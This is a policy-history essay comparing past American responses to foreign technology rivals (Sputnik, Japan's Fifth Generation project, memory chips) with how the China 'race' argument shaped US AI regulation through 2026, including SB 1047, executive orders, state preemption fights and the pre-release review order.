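On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later it launched another, which weighed half a tonne and carried a dog. The first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in December.

Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and it showed that the Soviets had a more powerful rocket. They had made the rocket so large partly because their nuclear warheads were heavy. The United States was closer to launching a satellite than it appeared. In September 1956 the US Army had flown a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had carried fuel, but the administration had assigned the satellite launch to a different project.

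Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in science, education and weapons, and one result was the belief in a missile gap. There was some evidence for a Soviet lead in education, since Soviet institutes were graduating more than twice as many engineers as American universities, though many had narrow training. The evidence for a general lead in technology was weaker. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched several times as many satellites as the Soviet Union, including the first weather satellite and the first to return photographic film from orbit. Soviet rockets could still lift heavier loads, and in April 1961 the Soviet Union sent the first person into space.

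Eisenhower told reporters five days after the launch that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He nevertheless approved three large programmes within a year:

- The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created in February 1958, ran military space projects at first. It soon lost most of them to NASA and the armed services and turned to other research, including computing.
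- NASA, the civilian space agency, opened in October 1958 with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency. Its budget peaked in 1966 at almost $6 billion, more than 4 percent of federal spending, and it landed people on the Moon in 1969.
- The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

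Sputnik was only one motive for the education act. Its main sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal aid for education for years before Sputnik, but opponents feared federal control of schools. Putting "defense" in the title made the aid easier to support. More than a million students borrowed money under the act in its first decade.

None of these three laws and programmes relaxed a safety or competition rule. Congress did loosen nuclear secrecy in July 1958 so that the United States could share weapons designs with Britain. The British had wanted this since 1946, and Sputnik helped persuade Eisenhower to ask Congress for the change. The education act added a restriction by requiring students who took its money to swear that they did not support subversive organisations. Congress dropped that requirement in 1962 after many universities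 protested.

ARPA made its most important contribution in 1969, when it connected the first computers in the ARPANET. The internet developed from that network, which had little to do with satellites. An exaggerated fear of general Soviet superiority had helped create an unusually successful research agency. But nobody in 1958 was planning a computer network, so the agency's supporters could not have used one to justify its cost.

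### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

By the early 1980s, the feared rival was Japan. *Keynotes of the Japanese Economy and Trade Policy in the 1980s* describes how the Japanese government wanted the country to develop its own technology now that it had largely caught up with Europe and the United States. The government hoped fifth-generation computers would be one of the leading industries.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build fifth-generation computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The project's planners hoped for machines that could understand speech, interpret pictures and translate between languages with 90 percent accuracy. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the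 computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that such machines might allow Japan to dominate the computer industry, and called for a national American response.

The project spent about $400 million in ten years. Its researchers built parallel machines that could make over 100 million logical inferences a second, within their original target range. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, few customers wanted them, and ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

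Americans had good reasons to take the project seriously, since MITI had helped Japanese companies catch up in chips and mainframe computers. But they mistook a list of research goals for a forecast. The chip and mainframe companies had known what they had to build, while nobody in 1982 knew how to make a computer understand ordinary speech.

ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. The plan's subtitle included the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology", which echoed the Japanese name. The plan called for about $600 million over five years to develop a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA's managers had already wanted more money for AI and advanced chips, and the Japanese project helped them get it from Congress.

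DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over a decade without producing the general machine intelligence it had hoped for. The self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions, but it was far from useful to the army. DARPA cut much of the AI work in the late 1980s. The money helped build up American research on parallel computers, speech recognition and computer vision, which all proved useful later. The United States had copied Japan's goals and some of its overconfidence, although it funded a wider range of approaches.

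### Antitrust relief for joint research

American companies also wanted to do research together, as the Japanese did. According to the National Academies, a group of them set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) largely in response to the Fifth Generation project. MCC spent about $55 million a year, almost all of it from private companies.

Companies that cooperate on research can also collude to fix prices, exclude competitors or slow innovation. Under American antitrust law, anyone they harmed could sue for three times the damage. In October 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act. Courts had to weigh a research venture's benefits for competition against its harms, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If a venture had registered with the government, plaintiffs could recover only their actual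 losses. The act gave no immunity, but in some cases plaintiffs who lost had to pay the venture's legal fees.

The House passed its version of the National Cooperative Research Act by 417 to 0, and the Senate passed its version by 97 to 0. The legal scholar Christopher Wright attributes this support mainly to worry about international competitiveness in his 1986 analysis, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*. The trade deficit exceeded $100 billion a year, and the United States had lost market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Senator Dennis DeConcini complained that Japan let its companies do joint research on computers, robots and lasers. Wright finds that Congress was generally right about foreign antitrust law.

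The Fifth Generation project can explain only part of this. Federal officials had considered antitrust exemptions for joint research as early as 1979, three years before the project began. Members of Congress also wanted to help steel, car and drug companies, which had little to do with artificial intelligence.

It is less clear that antitrust law had been holding back research. Wright cites one estimate that American companies halved their new research spending between 1980–81 and 1982–83, and another that company research spending grew 6.6 percent a year from 1976 to 1984. Neither figure isolates the effect of antitrust law. A senior Commerce Department official testified that no major company's lawyer would let its chief executive risk triple damages on joint research, but MCC's founders had already gone ahead. Multinational Monitor (1984), a magazine critical of large corporations, called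 the venture an unprecedented challenge to antitrust law and reported that the Justice Department had informally approved it before the act existed. That approval did not protect MCC from private lawsuits, so the act still reduced its risk.

Reducing triple damages to single damages was a real change, although the sponsors insisted that they were only clarifying the law. Their description did fit the instruction to weigh benefits against harms, which courts might well have done anyway. Companies registered several hundred ventures over the following decade. MCC never produced the breakthroughs its founders had hoped for, and its members voted to close it in 2000.

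Wright argued that Congress should not use the act as a precedent for relaxing antitrust law further until it had more time to judge the act's effects. In 1993, after it had become clear that the Fifth Generation project had fallen short, Congress extended the same protection to joint production.

### Japan's lead in memory chips

Fear of Japanese memory chips had a much firmer basis. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on. American companies created the market in 1970, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies made roughly 80 percent of the world's DRAM. Their chips were cheaper and often more reliable. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the business in 1985, and Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only major American companies still selling DRAM on the open market. In 1986 Japan also passed the United States in total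 chip sales.

American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement. Japan promised to stop its companies from dumping chips and, in a side letter, recognised the American industry's hope that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from about a tenth to a fifth within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

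Foreign companies reached the 20 percent target in late 1992, about a year behind schedule. The agreement also raised DRAM prices, which hurt American computer makers and gave Japanese chip companies large profits during the shortage of 1988. High prices also helped South Korea's Samsung, which expanded quickly and became the world's largest DRAM producer in the early 1990s.

In 1987 fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the companies matched it. SEMATECH could register under the 1984 act, so it did not need a new antitrust exemption. It first planned to develop manufacturing processes for its members, but soon concentrated on helping the American companies that supplied its members' equipment.

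The United States regained first place in chip sales in 1993. SEMATECH's supporters gave it much of the credit, but American companies had also moved from memory to microprocessors, where they were strong, and Intel began that move before SEMATECH existed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH cut its members' own research spending by about $300 million a year. This fits the idea that sharing results let them avoid duplicate work. But if sharing saved them that much, they could have afforded to run the consortium without government money. SEMATECH gave up its federal funding in 1996 and kept operating.

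### Which fears loosened rules

| What Americans feared | How accurate it was | Main response | Effect on domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Soviet reactors | Rivals were first, but had no lasting lead | Private reactors from 1954, Price-Anderson Act | Limited liability, stricter licensing |
| Soviet satellites | A real first and stronger rockets, but no general lead | ARPA, NASA, education act | Looser nuclear secrecy towards Britain |
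| Fifth Generation computers | Too high | Strategic Computing, support for the 1984 act | Lower antitrust damages |
| Memory chips | Accurate | Chip agreement, SEMATECH | No new exemption |

The accuracy of the fear does not predict whether Congress loosened a rule. Japan's lead in memory chips was the best documented of these threats, and it led to trade restrictions and subsidies. The Fifth Generation project, which was the most overestimated, contributed to a spending programme and antitrust relief.

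A better predictor is whether the government was relying on private companies that could blame a particular law for holding them back. Nuclear companies could blame unlimited liability, and computer companies could blame triple damages. The government was going to build a satellite itself, and no such law stood in its way. Chip makers mostly blamed Japanese prices, so they asked for protection from imports. Both legal changes also cost the Treasury little at first, which helped them pass. The Gore-Holifield bill, which would have required a large government building programme, failed narrowly. Price-Anderson passed the House a year later on a voice vote, with so little interest that members had trouble keeping a quorum.

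Four episodes are too few to prove this, and all of them are famous because the fear led to something. The supersonic airliner is a counterexample. In the 1960s Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144, and supporters of an American version warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971 because of its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Two years later the government banned civil aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over land. Aircraft makers could cite foreign competition as a reason to oppose the ban, but they still lost. However, they were also asking for a great deal of public money, and voters could easily imagine the noise. The fear also proved mistaken, since airlines put only 14 Concordes into service and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

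Frontier AI resembles the nuclear and antitrust cases because private companies do the work and can point to rules that they say slow them down. But General Electric could threaten to stop building reactors, whereas the leading AI companies have kept building AI without special protection from liability. This makes it easier to doubt their warnings about how they would respond to a rule.

Congress can also usually undo spending more easily than legal changes, because a subsidy needs new money every year, while a legal protection stays in force until it expires or somebody changes it. DARPA could cut its AI projects when they disappointed, and SEMATECH's subsidy lasted less than a decade, although much of the missile programme survived the discovery that the missile gap did not exist. Congress gave the original Price-Anderson programme ten years, to help an industry with no operating record.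 It has since raised the liability limit and made the industry pay for most of the coverage, but it has also renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act to 2065.

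## How the race argument has shaped American AI rules

In 1957 General Electric pressed Congress by threatening to stop work on a reactor, but technology companies have more often warned Congress that rivals would gain if they slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave such a warning in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. As Transformer recounts, he argued that if the government restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

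Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but his warning was probably not the main reason. The two parties came close to a deal in 2022 but disagreed over whether it should override state laws and when people could sue. Since 2008, Illinois has had the kind of rule he was warning about, which requires companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and in 2021 it shut down its facial recognition system.

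### What companies used China to ask for

By 2025 companies were using the race argument to support a wide range of requests. That March, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the document's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

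Some of these requests have a plausible connection to China. If Chinese labs can train on copyrighted books without paying and American labs cannot, the American labs have higher costs or less data. But when a company cites competition with China to justify every request on its list, officials cannot tell from the list which requests matter most to that competition.

Companies also took the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates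 friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, so it is not a neutral source, although it acknowledges that some people who make the race argument believe it. Sacks was exaggerating, because companies and their allies lost several campaigns in which they invoked China.

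### SB 1047 and Biden's order

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

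Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message does not mention China or any other foreign rival. He objected that the bill judged models by their cost and computing power rather than their use, so it might miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones. He worried about curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he disagreed that a state had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

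The race argument may still have reached the governor indirectly, through companies or through members of Congress who opposed the bill, such as Nancy Pelosi. But OpenAI's letter against the bill warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. If the governor took that warning seriously, he would have been at least as concerned about competition from states like Texas as about competition from China.

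President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of very large models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of safety tests. In the same order, Biden promised that responsible innovation would "allow the United States to lead in AI".

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. The revocation document criticized Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, and did not mention China. Trump had been promising to cancel the AI order since December 2023, and the 2024 Republican platform said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, so DeepSeek's release of R1 on the day of the revocation cannot have caused the decision. David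 Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order that made America's "global AI dominance" the official aim.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 federal actions. Its preamble quotes Trump calling technological dominance a "national security imperative" because global competitors are racing to exploit AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. The plan told agencies to find and remove federal rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding.

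The plan accepted some checks on AI despite the competition with China. It asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CIO Dive reported that on the day of the plan's release, Trump also banned the government from buying AI "infused with partisan bias". The ban imposed a new requirement on American developers who wanted federal customers, and it is hard to see how it would help them beat China. The administration was evidently willing to burden AI companies when it cared enough about another goal.

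### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed Mike Johnson's ten-year block on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without the block, the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. The National Law Review recalled that vote when the White House tried again to block state AI laws in November.

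Opposition to the block was weaker than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it, because his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just collapsed. Still, the block's supporters had clearly failed to find a majority. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians, whose voices are covered by a Tennessee law against AI imitation. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general did not want to lose their powers. They could all oppose the block without disputing its supporters' claims about China.

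In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that House Republicans were seeking support for a new version of the preemption proposal, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Congress left it out of the bill.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December. Its opening ties AI leadership to national security and American dominance, as shown in Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order*, which compares that opening with the leaked draft. In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous.

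The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law concerns decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan, so it has little effect on how soon an American lab can build a stronger model. In the December order, the administration also objected that the law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. That objection is to the law's values and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

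Since December, the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws by arguing that a president cannot repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill with a narrower block on state AI laws, which would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. A year earlier, supporters of preemption had asked for ten years and offered no federal safety rules. Labour unions and consumer groups still opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected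 it within hours. Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The race argument had its most visible effect on a plan for pre-release review, which the White House wrote after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some officials had other warnings too. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) attributes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement partly to banks' fears of an attack on the systems that move money.

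On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign his executive order on AI the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Binkley (2026) reported the postponement for the Associated Press in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that the United States was leading China, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

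David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump before the cancellation. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), puts the call on Thursday morning, while Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a report that Sacks raised the matter on Wednesday night. In both accounts, he warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American companies and help China. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also pushed against the order, Fortune (2026) reported, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting.

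Other explanations soon appeared. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites several people who said that some chief executives could not attend. This could explain why the ceremony was postponed, but Trump could still have signed the order without them, as he did 12 days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who thought that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something "doomers" wanted. This explanation is harder to rule out, because a president who dislikes regulation will readily accept an argument against it. Still, Trump's explanation closely matched what Sacks had reportedly just told him, so the race argument probably affected at least the timing.

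Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The leaked draft and the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, are almost the same:

| | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
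| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models the order covers | Director of the National Security Agency | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Compulsory licensing or approval | Order does not authorise it | Order does not authorise it |

The remaining differences are small changes of wording. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) called the draft "nearly identical", and the lobbying firm BGR found the same two notable differences. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but had "lost the war".

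The order counts the review days before developers give a model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get early access to find and fix weaknesses. Many people instead described the review as lasting 30 or 90 days before a model's public release. The order does not set how long the partners have the model before the public does. A developer that took part could therefore wait more than 30 days before selling its model to the public, or much less, since 30 days is only the maximum for the government's access.

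Neither text names China. The White House's fact sheet for the signed order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order aims to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and continue American leadership in AI. The draft also called the United States the world leader and credited this to the country's refusal to burden companies with regulation.

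CAISI estimated that China's best tested model was about eight months behind in spring 2026. If every American lab had taken part under the draft, waited the full 90 days and done nothing to shorten the delay, the American lead in released models would have fallen to about five months. With a 30-day wait, it would have fallen to about seven. By David Sacks's own estimate that June, the lead was six to nine months, so even a 90-day wait would have left at least three.

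Even those figures are too pessimistic, because the labs could have kept doing research during the review, and Chinese labs cannot distil a model before they can use it. Time with trusted partners would have added to the delay, though. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the review but accept that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving market. They also doubt that CAISI has enough staff, citing a three-month period in which companies released six models.

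Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory does not depend on those numbers. A government that has built a testing system may well require companies to use it. But the draft contained an explicit statement that it did not authorise this, and Trump accepted the same statement in June. Nothing publicly known about China's models seems to explain why an order seen as a threat to the American lead on 21 May was acceptable on 2 June. The shorter access period looks like a compromise between Sacks's side and Bessent's, which had wanted Trump to sign.

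Later in June the government went much further than the order. The White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. It had to use export control law because the country has no AI safety law. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise when a threat arrived. For the companies, a sudden ban on two leading models was surely worse than a voluntary review. The ban also shows that the administration would hold back American AI if it thought the immediate danger serious enough.

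### The September 2026 debate

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call to slow down. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated some agreement. Musk had reportedly helped stop a voluntary review in May.

Trump answered the next day, telling reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he thought winning would help deal with the risks. Winning might help with risks from a hostile country, since a stronger American model could help defend against a weaker Chinese one, but it would not help if the danger came from the American model.

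Over the following days Trump based his case less on China and more on the motives of the people calling for a slowdown. He called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Sacks's explanation was nearly the opposite of Trump's, since it implied that the rules would protect the leading companies rather than ruin them. He accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, which means using rules to protect established companies from newer rivals, and said that labs feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His replies, as reported in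 NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) and elsewhere, did not rely on China. If he had still feared for the American lead as he did in May, a voluntary slowdown by several of the largest developers should have alarmed him.

Johnson, by contrast, applied the race argument too broadly. He opposed a moratorium, but he also said that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Such a session could produce either a moratorium or the guardrails that Johnson himself agreed were needed. Congress might write either law badly in haste, which is a reasonable objection, but a bad law would not automatically put China ahead.

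Trump suspected that the proposed slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. They cannot both be right about who would gain, and a slowdown that bound both countries equally might favour neither.

Bessent made the most extreme statement about the stakes four days before Amodei's essay. At an event on 8 September, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). A week later he told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling America's closed models, and that the answer was more open-source AI from American developers (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). More open models would probably help American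 companies compete for users abroad, but they would not stop the copying, because anyone can download an open model.

By October Bessent was criticising the labs for raising alarm without offering solutions. He said that they had to own their risks, and that the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In May he had also supported pre-release review. A person can therefore believe that losing to China would be a catastrophe and still support testing American models and cooperating with Beijing on accidents. Sacks, who was much calmer about superintelligence, opposed the review.

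House Democrats promised to make AI a priority, but Congress passed no law to slow development that autumn. In November Amodei published principles for legislation. Any such bill would still need votes from members who had heard Johnson's warning.

### The state laws that passed anyway

While the federal government argued, three large states regulated frontier models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million. The law does not require particular tests before release. Newsom said it struck a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry thrive.

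New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as the news site The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

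Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The bills' requirements seem to explain these outcomes better than fear of China's capability does. If fear had decided these cases, they should have come in a different order. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, four months before R1, when few Americans were worried about Chinese models. Eight months after R1, he signed SB 53, a safety law that dropped the parts of SB 1047 developers had most disliked and that Anthropic supported. Illinois acted in the month that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

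Lobbyists using the race argument failed to stop the laws but may have helped weaken them. Hochul had heard from companies that wanted a lighter RAISE Act, and Trump's threats gave states a reason to avoid strict rules. But companies routinely persuade governors to soften bills in industries where China is no threat, so it is impossible to tell how much the race argument contributed.

### Interests, ideology and federalism

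Abiri attributes American policy in general to the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief assumes that a lead gained through speed will last, that oversight greatly slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions and argues that the belief survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story, and because the public is ready to see competition everywhere. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because all countries become more vulnerable as each drops its safeguards to get ahead.

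OpenAI's submission, the super PACs and Sacks's phone call all fit this account. It also explains why supporters of the race argument keep using it even when they hear that the American lead is safe for now. If people use the argument because it serves their interests, better estimates of China's models will not change their minds.

But powerful companies have been on both sides. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the review that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. In September, the heads of several leading developers supported a slowdown, and Trump refused. A government that simply served those developers would presumably have agreed. Abiri could answer that Nvidia and AI investors have interests too, and that a chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that the president is sure to reject. That may be true, but the explanation is then hard to test, because almost any decision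 will suit some powerful interest.

China has not matched the American deregulation either. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China. One from 2023 requires companies to register a generative model and test it extensively before the public can use it, which is far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order. Beijing mostly wanted to protect its censorship, so these are not the safeguards that Abiri has in mind. Still, Chinese leaders have evidently not concluded that they must stop regulating to win.

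Ideology explains some decisions better than Abiri's account. Republicans had promised to revoke Biden's order long before R1, partly because they disliked its politics, and the attack on Colorado's law was similar. But conservatives do not all agree on AI rules. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his movement asked him to require testing of advanced models. Blackburn, a conservative Republican, helped defeat the moratorium.

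Lobbying money has had mixed results. It may have helped defeat SB 1047, although Newsom's published reasons were about the bill's design. More than $100 million for Leading the Future did not prevent the New York and Illinois laws, and several years of industry pressure have not produced a federal law blocking state AI rules.

Federalism accounts for most of the difference between Washington and the states. Opponents of preemption only had to stop one bill in the Senate, while companies that wanted no rules at all had to win in every state. The race argument is also about the nation, so if China takes the lead in AI, voters may well blame the president but are unlikely to blame a governor. A president can also change his mind after one phone call, whereas a legislature has many members with other concerns, such as children, musicians or their own state's powers.

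These cases are too few to be conclusive, but the race argument was most effective when one person could decide alone. The clearest example is the order on pre-release review, where the measurable effects were a 12-day delay and 60 fewer days of government access. In the other cases, the argument was one of several reasons for the decision or was used to justify it afterward.

Overestimating China's present capability played little part in the federal decisions of 2026. Trump said repeatedly that the United States was ahead, and Sacks gave an accurate figure for the lead. If they were wrong about the review, they more likely misjudged how much a voluntary process would slow American companies.

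## Policy in the United States and Europe after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If fear of Chinese AI drives policy, its effects should be easiest to see when opinion of Chinese AI suddenly rises. This happened after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and again after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Opinion in Washington changed within days, much faster than Chinese labs can improve, so comparing policy before and after each time is a rough test of how the fear affects policy.

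The comparison mainly shows the order of events. If officials were already working on a measure before a model's release, the release did not start that work, although it may have sped it up. If policy moved in the opposite direction from the one fear would encourage, something else probably mattered more. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either model. R1 came out on the day Trump took office. K3 came out three months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview and less than four months before the midterm elections, while the administration was trying to avoid friction with Beijing.

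Fear of China can also lead either to looser rules for American developers or to new restrictions on Chinese ones.

### After R1

Most Americans first heard of R1 about a week after its release, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the model a "wake-up call", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Many people repeated the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million, and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. People who compared the figure with an American lab's whole budget therefore overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency, even if they were right that its model was only months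 behind.

This mistake affected the debate over chip export controls, which would look futile if a few million dollars were enough to train a frontier model. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that the controls had become more important.

The quickest measures restricted the use of DeepSeek in government. The US Navy told its members not to use it, Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Officials were mostly worried that users' data would end up in China. A much weaker Chinese chatbot would raise the same worry, although few people would have installed it, so these bans are little evidence of how officials rated R1's ability.

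Broader restrictions on Chinese models failed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four that officials considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about the labs.
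- Trump could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. An interagency panel did approve adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration had still not added them in June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

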